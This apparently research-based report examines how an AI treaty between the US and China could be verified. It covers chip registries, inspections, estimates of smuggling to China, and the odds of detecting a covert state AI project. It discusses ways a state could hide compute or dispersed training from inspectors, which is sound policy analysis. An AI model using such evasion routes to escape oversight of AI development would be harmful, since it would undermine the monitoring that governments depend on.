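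Better algorithms would gradually make the limit less effective. The authors cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 would have to drop to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Inspectors would soon have reason to check ordinary people's computers. To avoid this, the draft also restricts research into more efficient AI training, and relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce the restriction. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but their ideas are much harder to monitor than a building full of chips.

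The authors believe that their treaty would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but concede that it would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and impose costs on industry. Their confidence in the technology depends on accepting these drawbacks, because inspectors with continuous access can do by hand much of what future devices might do discreetly. Of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only one requires states to gather their chips in monitored facilities. Six rely on challenge inspections (visits at short notice), and five on tamper-proof cameras.

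### What is ready in late 2026

| Tool | Access it needs | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records and chip registry | Production and sales data | Feasible now, but weak on older chips |
| On-site counts and cameras | Entry to data centres | Feasible now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff who can speak freely | Feasible now, with unknown reliability |
| Location signals | A secure key in or beside each chip | Known method, but probably insecure against a state on existing chips |
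| Power sensors | Supply cables and an honest reference recording | Tested on 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Network taps and re-running | Network cables and a secure cluster | Pilot on one rack |
| Proofs of inference | A fingerprint of the model | Working prototype with high overhead |
| Data centre that both states trust | Joint inspection of its hardware and code | Proposal |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an assessment that the most rigorous audits, which include destructive tests of sample chips and monitoring for deliberate deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

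The newer tools are at the stage of small demonstrations. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot by the engineering firm Amodo that combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory, which would stop a data centre from building up a new model there between checks. Naci Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that participants in a two-day Berkeley workshop mostly agreed that a first complete system should include both devices that technicians can add to existing data centre hardware and a verification cluster that can send out very little data. That agreement should keep specialists from duplicating effort, but it doesn't show whether the system would work.

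In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps after only a few. Alexander estimates that the full equipment in *AI 2040* would take one or two years. In that scenario, two frightened governments make this a priority and can begin with the easier task of ruling out training altogether. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed a hard problem, in which developers can split training between distant sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even that work.

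Neither estimate describes the current pace of work. Few firms and researchers are building these systems, and no published pilot has been tested against a government trying to defeat it.

### How far the comparison with nuclear inspectors goes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is the usual model for AI inspectors. It keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, watches them with remote cameras, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images. Most of these methods have a clear equivalent for AI chips. A chip registry would correspond to the accounts of nuclear material, site visits and cameras would hardly change, and satellites can find large data centres.

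The exception is environmental sampling. Nuclear work can leave traces that inspectors collect with a cloth and analyse in a laboratory, but chips leave no such traces and look much like other computer parts from a distance. Scher and Thiergart conclude that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find, which is a large part of their case for never losing track of them.

Uranium in a sealed store can't be made into a bomb while the seal is intact, so its location is most of what an inspector needs to know. But a chip can be used to break a treaty without being moved. The closer comparison is a centrifuge plant, which can enrich uranium for power stations or to weapons grade. Inspectors there can tell which by measuring the uranium. But whether a program counts as forbidden training depends partly on the definition, and clever programmers will look for gaps in it.

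Unlike the uranium needed for a bomb, the compute needed for a given AI capability also shrinks by a factor of three each year, so an AI agency would have to keep extending its inspections to smaller sites or persuade governments to restrict research. The IAEA has never had to extend inspections to smaller sites on anything like this scale.

AI chips are in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear material. They come from a few factories, whereas uranium ore is found in many countries. Harack and colleagues also argue that digital activity need not be harder to verify than physical activity, since cryptography already lets strangers check one another's claims over the internet. Inspectors could in principle use the fingerprints of a data centre's work to check a claim about what it did last month, even if they weren't there at the time.

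### Which gaps could stop a deal

A treaty that only requires states to declare their chips and admit inspectors needs no new technology. If the United States and China don't sign one, the reason will be politics or fear of what inspectors would learn.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) notes that pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they stayed shut. It is much easier to check that a building is using no power than what a million busy chips are doing. But the same chips run the AI that businesses and the public use, so few leaders would agree to a shutdown unless a disaster had already happened. Checks that allow inference while ruling out training would let the data centres reopen. David, who doesn't claim expertise, thinks that having such checks closer to ready makes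 a treaty cheaper and therefore more likely. In Gan's model, lower monitoring costs make a pause possible for longer, which supports that reasoning.

Plan A's second stage, in which training resumes under a ceiling, can't work without a reliable way to verify training. More inspectors would help, but they can't tell how capable a new model will be by looking at the hardware. If no such method is developed, the parties would have to extend the pause or rely on trust.

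Confidential checks matter most at sensitive sites. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. That may be acceptable at a commercial data centre, but a government would refuse such access at a military or intelligence site. If a treaty exempted those sites, they would be an obvious place to cheat. A lack of confidential checks could therefore block an agreement that covers all compute, while only making a narrower one less attractive.

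Other gaps would only weaken a deal. Inspectors and cameras can replace location signals at declared sites, and re-running can replace cryptographic proofs. No single method has to be very good if several work independently. If each method has a 40 percent chance of catching a covert project, two would together have a 64 percent chance and three a 78 percent chance. The threshold in the earlier example with a stolen model was 64 percent. Real methods are less independent, because a state that can silence whistleblowers can also coach the staff inspectors interview.

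Preparation could change what governments are willing to negotiate. Harack and colleagues give the example of the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually helped produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The verification equipment for AI will take at least a year or two to finish. A crisis might frighten both governments before then, and they could agree to count their chips or switch them off but would find it hard to agree on anything in between.

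## What chip smuggling shows about tracking

The United States has tried since October 2022 to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. Exporters need a licence to sell them there, and the government refuses by default. These export controls are the closest thing to a field test of chip tracking against a country that doesn't cooperate. American officials can ask chip companies for sales records, but they can't freely enter Chinese data centres to count the chips.

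The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, also had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, so they have little reason to find out where their chips end up.

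### What the paperwork proves

For the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data for restricted Nvidia chips. The search turned up three likely routes into China:

- Chinese universities and research institutes procured at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
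- Traders diverted 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.
- Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its ownership is hard to trace, and some of its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The university orders looked ordinary. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a state telecommunications institute that bought four A100s for a "communications management platform". Buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

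The universities paid about $30,000 a chip on average. At that price the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips, so the first two routes add up to roughly 500. Kondi thinks the findings almost certainly undercount the chips, because they include only those that the available documents mention explicitly.

A larger search by Costello (2026), for the data company WireScreen, covered more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. Many of the notices named Nvidia products and appeared on official military procurement channels. The buyers could be open because selling these chips isn't illegal within China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A government that had promised to declare all its chips would be very unlikely to advertise for chips it meant to hide, so researchers would lose some of their best evidence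 when they needed it to check compliance with a treaty.

The Megaspeed case comes closest to a real inspection. Journalists quoted by Epoch AI reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own physical count across Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 chips is more than a third of the imports. The comparison couldn't show where those chips were, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them reached China.

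### From hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands

Estimates of the total are far higher than the documented purchases. Grunewald and Fist used a statistical model to extrapolate from cases in the press, and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call this data patchy and probably unreliable.

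In 2023 the same authors estimated a 50 percent chance that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate was eleven times as high, which is a reason to be cautious about confident forecasts that few chips will be smuggled.

Epoch AI estimated the total amount of smuggled compute in two ways. The first started with allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The researchers lowered this figure to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by how much each one sells, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two produced a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's compute.

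The table gives medians with 90 percent ranges, as Epoch AI reports them. It includes an estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
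| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its count of dealers. Two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro, also make up nearly 90 percent of the alleged diversions. In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, but the indictment explicitly says only that $510 million worth of servers reached China.

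The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling is noticed. Epoch AI's central guess is 25 percent, with a range from 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the earlier worked example, inspectors needed a 40 percent chance of detection to deter cheating. Export enforcement may well fall short of that, although catching a shipment is a different task from finding a secret AI project.

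### What officials allege about the Chinese state

In November 2026 the New York Times reported that China's main intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, had spent at least two years running a campaign to get around the export controls. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026), a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, reportedly helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips. The claim comes from current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe.

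The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) describes an earlier New York Times report based on company filings and a confidential analysis by the intelligence firm Strider Technologies. According to that report, about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding had flowed through companies associated with the family or business associates of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Some of the money paid for data centres that received Nvidia chips, but the research did not establish whether the Chinese military had used them. American officials also allege that Huang worked with Chinese intelligence. China calls the espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

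The records therefore support the claims that state institutions bought restricted chips and that state money reached companies in the trade. The claim that the ministry directed the smuggling is still an allegation. The difference matters for a treaty because a Chinese government that had signed could order companies smuggling for profit to declare their chips. If the ministry organises the smuggling, however, China already has an agency with practice in hiding chips from foreign investigators.

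Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling for the first time on 3 December (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had complied with the export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

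House investigators had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours two days earlier. By the committees' count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he says in his defence that Nvidia didn't know, and that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told the company.

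If Huang is right, the company with the best sales records in the industry could not tell where its chips had gone. If the letters contain clear warnings, its records were good enough to raise suspicion, but nobody acted in time. A treaty that relied on sellers' records would have to make sure both that the records show where chips end up and that someone acts promptly on warnings.

### Making chips report where they are

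Grunewald and Fist recommend that owners outside the United States periodically prove that their chips are not in China, using the timed signals described in the previous section. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026).

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia would not say whether the product could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A monitoring tool that customers control is of little use against a customer who is secretly reselling the chips.

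The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on exported chips. The Senate version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, gives exporters 180 days to add the checks and requires reports of any diversion or tampering. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him, though never in writing, that the company could add the checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also objects that the added features could give attackers a way into the chips.

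The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A separate bill to reward whistleblowers passed the Senate in May, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

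One of the bills attached to the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. That could work against the tracking effort by encouraging smuggling. Epoch AI attributes part of the 2025 growth in smuggling to tighter controls, which gave Chinese buyers more reason to use the black market.

The location requirement may also be weaker than it sounds. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would let an exporter rely on location signals, periodic site audits, or certificates from an American-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips. Certificates are a form of record, and smugglers have already learned to get around records.

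Even a reliable signal cannot always show where a chip is or who is using it. A smuggled chip can stop responding, in which case officials know that it is missing but not where it is. A chip can also stay in its registered building while someone in another country uses it. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott cited reports at the December hearing that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Renting chips this way is generally legal, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate.

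### Does the evidence fit 98.5 percent?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, or about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 7 percent. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the *AI 2040* plan, puts the share of chips that the two governments track at 98.5 percent. The remaining 1.5 percent is near the low end of Epoch's range. If Epoch's median is right, a treaty would have to halve the leakage rate to reach that level.

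Inspectors might manage that, because a treaty would let them into the Chinese data centres that export officials can't enter. Owners also hide smuggled chips mainly from the US government. A Chinese company that bought them to run a chatbot might declare them if the treaty promised not to punish it or confiscate the chips. If owners declared half of the smuggled chips, then even if inspectors found no hidden sites, the missing share would fall to 1.5 percent.

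The chips already missing would also matter less over time. *AI 2040* assumes a world stock of about 280 million H100-equivalents at the time of the count in 2029. The 660,000 smuggled through 2025 would be 0.24 percent of that. But if 3 percent of all chips kept going missing until then, the total would reach 8.4 million, twice what the plan allows. Tracking new chips from now on would therefore help a future treaty more than searching for old ones.

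But a worldwide percentage can hide a large gap in one country. China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, according to the Epoch AI figure given at the start. If all of the missing 1.5 percent were there, inspectors would meet the plan's standard while overlooking about 15 percent of China's chips. The United States would care much more about that 15 percent than about the worldwide figure.

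The smuggling estimates also cover only foreign chips smuggled into China. They don't measure how many Huawei chips the Chinese government could divert at the factory, where no foreign seller has a record of them. A government that expected to sign a treaty in 2029 could start setting those chips aside in 2027. To reach 98.5 percent with any confidence, inspectors would need the factories' production records from before the treaty and a way to check that nobody had altered them.

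## How large a secret AI project could be, and how likely it is to be found

Some of the chips that inspectors failed to find would be running in universities or small companies, not in a secret project. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in data centres large enough to declare, so inspectors might struggle to count the last 1 percent even if nobody cheated. A government that wanted to use missing chips for a covert project would still have to gather them, power them and find people to run them.

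### What the missing 1.5 percent refers to

Plan A's figure of 98.5 percent could refer to the share of chips under audit worldwide or only in China. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander first applies it to all existing chips, but later writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit. *AI 2040* assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. Inspectors would miss 3 million of them if the figure covers the whole world, or 300,000 if it covers only China and China still has a tenth of the world's compute.

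The group's own analysis fits the worldwide reading better. AI Futures Project estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The top of that range is close to the missing 1.5 percent, so 3 million is probably near the group's worst case rather than its expected figure.

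Their median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds the chips later. The scenario's covert-project branch uses about 500,000, which is 0.25 percent of the 200 million.

| Hidden compute | H100-equivalents | Share of world stock (200 million) | Share of China's stock (20 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percent of China's chips | 300,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% |
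| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Authors' median for diversion | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| 1.5 percent of the world's chips | 3 million | 1.5% | 15% |

These estimates assume that the United States enforces the plan competently and that China starts only a year ahead. With an earlier start or weaker enforcement, China could divert more.

The 400-fold gap also exaggerates how far behind the project would be. Only about half of the world's compute in the scenario goes to AI research and development, and many companies share that half. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's review, a member of the *AI 2040* team said a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal. That comparison is more useful for judging how long the project would take.

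### How much compute China has now

The Chinese government puts the country's AI computing power at 1,882 exaflops, or 1,882 billion billion calculations a second, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The headline compares this total with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers, though the article notes that the two figures are not directly comparable. The total is also poor evidence of a secret stockpile, because a ministry announced it publicly.

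The figure is more modest in H100-equivalents. An H100 performs about 10^15 sixteen-bit calculations a second, or twice as many eight-bit ones. The ministry's total would equal about 1.9 million H100s if it counted sixteen-bit calculations, or about 940,000 if it counted eight-bit ones.

Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute, which it says is about a third of China's total, implies a similar total of roughly 2 million at the end of 2025. But the ministry and Epoch AI may not count the same chips, so the match could be a coincidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the question unanswered and approaches it in two ways, by adding up every chip China could have obtained and by working out how many its AI models need.

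If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in total, a covert project with 500,000 would use a quarter of them. If China's stock grows to 20 million by 2029, the same project would use only 2.5%. It would then be much easier to hide in the national accounts, but also further behind everyone else.

Enough foreign chips have already reached China despite export controls to supply a project of this size. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up there total more than 1.5 gigawatts. At about a kilowatt each, that is about 1.5 million H100s, the same as the median for 2029 in *AI 2040*, though many of the chips are probably doing commercial work.

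A secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have to build about six data centres the size of Huawei's at Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, based on Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate of Horinger's capacity. It would still have less than half the computing power of Colossus 2.

### Why the authors expect it to take more than a decade

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, since they often have to train a model to find out whether a change helps. Once AI systems do much of the research, they also need compute to run. A project with less compute can therefore run fewer experiments and fewer AI systems to do the research.

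AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the move to superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger cuts, a project with *g* times less compute is slower by a factor of *g* raised to the power 0.78. A project with 30 times less compute would then be about 14 times slower.

In the group's race scenario, a leading company takes about a year to get from automated programming to superintelligence. A covert project starting from the same point would need about 14 years. This is consistent with *Introducing Plan A*, where Alexander reports that the authors expect a hidden military project to take "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. But the group's range for the effect of compute gives anything from 6 to 22 years. At the low end, a covert project starting in 2029 would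 reach superintelligence in 2035, when Plan A has only just reached its long pause.

The project's size matters just as much. If the 30-fold gap applies to the scenario's project, which has 500,000 H100-equivalents, a project with the median estimate of 1.5 million would face only a tenfold gap and would need about six years.

The team member in the discussion under Mowshowitz's review estimated a chance of about 10 percent that an undetected covert project would reach "TED-AI" (AI that outperforms top human experts at practically everything) before 2040. They thought the deal was about five times as likely to break down or degrade by then. On these estimates, a government deciding whether to sign should worry more about the agreement failing than about losing to a secret project.

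Plan A allows legal AI to match top human experts from 2035, so a covert project would not win the race just by reaching that level. The danger is that it could continue past that level while the legal projects waited.

One reader of AI Futures Project's post objected that a small project may already have enough raw computing power. The reader estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. A project with 1.5 million H100s would then have the computing power of more than a million brains, so somebody who discovered a brain-like design might need no more chips. Someone answering a similar objection under Mowshowitz's review replied that sudden breakthroughs that work with little compute seem to be rare, and that people have long been able to think about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair reason to consider such a breakthrough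 unlikely, but inspectors could do little about it if it happened.

### What would shorten the work

Leaked algorithms are the most obvious shortcut, but under Plan A nobody would need to leak them because companies would publish nearly all their research. If that published work made training and running AI three times as efficient, the covert project would gain roughly as much as if it had tripled its chips. Its gap would shrink from a factor of 30 to a factor of 10, and the time it needed would fall from 14 years to six. At the rate of improvement cited in MIRI's draft treaty, a threefold gain takes about a year.

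*AI 2040* proposes to prevent this by improving legal AI mainly through more compute and strictly limiting new algorithms, because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not another country's data centre. The drawback is that the stock of chips available for a renewed race keeps growing. AI Futures Project cites Tom Davidson's term for this, "dry tinder", and suggests that someone write a version of the plan that limits compute instead.

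A covert project might also discover algorithms by itself. MIRI's treaty team cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s to develop and test. One reader of *AI 2040* argues that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both could be right if most ideas need only small experiments but the few that need large ones account for most of the gains. AI Futures Project wants researchers to study how much progress depends on scale, since its limits on algorithms may not work if small experiments are enough.

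Better chips have a slower effect. Chips already hidden don't improve, and some will burn out. But *Introducing Plan A* warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, so a model that now takes a data centre the size of a city might one day need only the equipment of a university. If one new chip does the work of ten H100s, a project that obtains 50,000 new chips has 500,000 H100-equivalents.

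A stolen model would let the project skip work that others have already done. If it took the project halfway to its goal, the project would need seven years instead of 14. In *AI 2040* the two governments soon become confident that they can prevent theft, and training resumes in January 2030. AI Futures Project says that date could slip without harming the plan, but the plan depends to some extent on the parties eventually agreeing whether theft is possible. AI Futures Project also wants better ways to limit how much a cheat could gain from distillation.

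The project could also save time by using the legal expert-level AIs for its research. *AI 2040* expects this to be very hard to do unnoticed, because the Consortium monitors what those AIs do.

These shortcuts matter more when everyone else has stopped developing AI. In Plan A, a project with 100,000 hidden chips would compete with legal AI that keeps improving for years. Under a complete halt in which governments also dismantled the chip industry, the same project might be the most advanced AI programme in the world.

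### MIRI's answer to the objection that states would cheat

MIRI's treaty team often hears the objection that China would sign an agreement and then start a secret project. The team replies that inspectors would find most of the chips and that the other parties would punish cheating severely enough to deter it.

The team expects inspectors to locate the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. That is 0.05 to 2.3 percent of the world stock of about 22 million at the end of 2025, close to the 0.1 to 1.4 percent in *AI 2040*. Both ranges depend heavily on judgement, so their similarity only weakly supports either. The researcher also expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall as they wear out, but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

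The proposal would also require training runs above 10^22 operations to use methods from an approved list, and inspectors could check the code automatically. A covert project would then have to test its new ideas at scale on its own chips rather than on monitored ones.

Punishment would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could escalate to destroying the cheat's AI infrastructure. The team thinks leaders would go this far because they would see superintelligence as a threat to their countries' existence. If inspections left too much doubt, leaders would spend billions of dollars on better ones or demand more access.

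This answer is convincing if both governments are equally frightened, but then neither has much reason to cheat. A government that signed under pressure and privately thinks the danger is exaggerated is a harder case, because it would be the most likely to start a secret project and to resist intrusive inspections.

A long halt would also leave the inspectors unsure what a hidden project could have achieved. One proposal is for the international authorities to run a closely supervised project of their own, with only as many chips as they think a cheat might have, to see how far it gets. The MIRI researcher has mixed feelings about this, since it might mean developing dangerous AI to keep up with a secret project that doesn't exist.

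### Four ways to find it

Inspectors have their best chance of catching a secret project while it is collecting chips, but supply records may only raise suspicion, as in the Megaspeed case. The *AI 2040* estimate covers diversion that leaves at most ambiguous evidence, so American officials might suspect such a project for years without being able to prove it existed.

**Electricity and satellites.** A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 500 megawatts at one kilowatt each, or just over 1,000 at Horinger's rate of about two kilowatts. A single building housing them all would be 50 to 100 times the size that satellites can reliably spot when nobody is hiding the building. Satellites can show that a large data centre exists, but inspectors have to go inside to learn what it does. If the project used many smaller sites, each would be harder to spot, but the project would need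 more deliveries, electricity connections and staff.

Intelligence agencies can look for missing researchers as well as missing chips. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks the group critical to progress probably numbers in the hundreds. One of its researchers guesses that without the top 500, progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. If several of these people left their jobs and stopped publishing, a foreign agency might well notice. The team also suggests placing permanent auditors in companies that used to do AI research. American nuclear power plants already have a similar arrangement, with two resident government inspectors at each plant.

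This channel gets weaker as AI takes over more of the research, because a project then needs fewer human experts. MIRI's team gives that as one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports the project that year is then about 10 percent with 100 people and 63 percent with 1,000. A government would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely, so the true chance could be far lower. Offering whistleblowers protection abroad and a reward might raise it.

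### Catching training spread over many sites

The 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty applies to groups of chips, defined partly by the speed of the connections between them. That left a gap for smaller groups that train a model together over ordinary internet connections. The treaty already banned this, but the ban is of little use if inspectors who find one small group can't tell that it is part of a larger project.

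MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes an attempt to close the gap. A researcher reviewed published experiments on dispersed training and built a simulator to estimate how well it would work on a larger scale. MIRI then added a second limit to the treaty, which requires owners to also register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The researcher estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model on unregistered chips and requires five times as many sites.

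The number of sites probably matters more than the cost, because a determined government can afford double the cost. The operation would need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one to set up and maintain the equipment, and any technician might report it. The United States and China could also inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence at one site might lead them to the rest. MIRI concludes that a cheat would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret.

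So far, dispersed training is also far behind ordinary training. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful dispersed run has reached about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, and it used specialised AI chips. Training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to an estimate from Plan A that the post cites, and nobody could organise that in secret.

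Better methods could change this. MIRI's simulator extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the estimate of five times as many sites could be too high or too low.

### How the channels combine

The earlier example, in which three methods each had a 40 percent chance of finding a project and a 78 percent chance together, assumed that the methods work independently. But a state that is good at keeping secrets will probably be good at defeating all three. If there is some chance that its secrecy defeats all three at once, each method must have a more than 40 percent chance of finding the project the rest of the time to keep its 40 percent average.

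| Chance that all three channels fail together for the same reason | Success of each channel otherwise | Chance that at least one finds the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 78% |
| 25% | 53% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 100% | 40% |

In the last row, the second and third channels add nothing. In the third row, the chance of detection falls below the 64 percent needed to deter cheating in the earlier stolen-model example. A few channels that fail for different reasons are therefore more useful than many that depend on the same access. Satellites and factory records are a good pair because silencing the staff of a hidden site affects neither.

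In *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project hopes that future AI will add stronger ways to detect secret projects. The group wants to speed up work on lie detectors and on AI auditors that can examine secret material without revealing it. With both, it expects the parties to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without them it is less sure, but it still thinks somebody would very probably find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. Lie detectors could also give governments a new way to control their own citizens, and the group wants their development to be open so that no government or company can monopolise them.

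### Finding it in time

A 78 percent chance of detection over seven years works out at about 20 percent a year. At that constant rate, the illustrative shortcuts from earlier would have these effects:

| Covert project | Years needed | Found before it finishes | Found at least a year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcuts | 14 | 96% | 95% |
| Stolen model takes it halfway | 7 | 79% | 74% |
| Algorithms three times as efficient | 6 | 74% | 67% |
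| Both | 3 | 49% | 36% |

Slow progress is the inspectors' main advantage, because it gives them more years to find a secret project. A shortcut would bring the goal closer and leave inspectors less time. Even a 14-year project might be easier to find in some years than in others. It is probably most exposed while its operators are collecting chips and connecting buildings to the electricity grid. If inspectors miss it then, their chance of finding it could fall well below 20 percent a year.

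The last column allows a year for governments to respond, which may be optimistic. They would have to agree that the evidence was good enough, demand access and decide what to do if the host refused.

None of these detection rates has been tested, because no government has yet tried to hide a large AI project from treaty inspectors. Researchers can't easily estimate a rate from past secret weapons programmes either, because they can count only the ones that were exposed. One participant in the debate about *AI 2040* puts the chance that spies would uncover a project with 100,000 hidden chips at more than 70 percent, but that is also a personal judgement. AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

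Exercises could provide better evidence. A government could ask one team to set up an undeclared cluster in its own country and another to try to find it using only the records and images that foreign inspectors would have. This would still be easier than finding a cluster hidden by a hostile state with several years to prepare.

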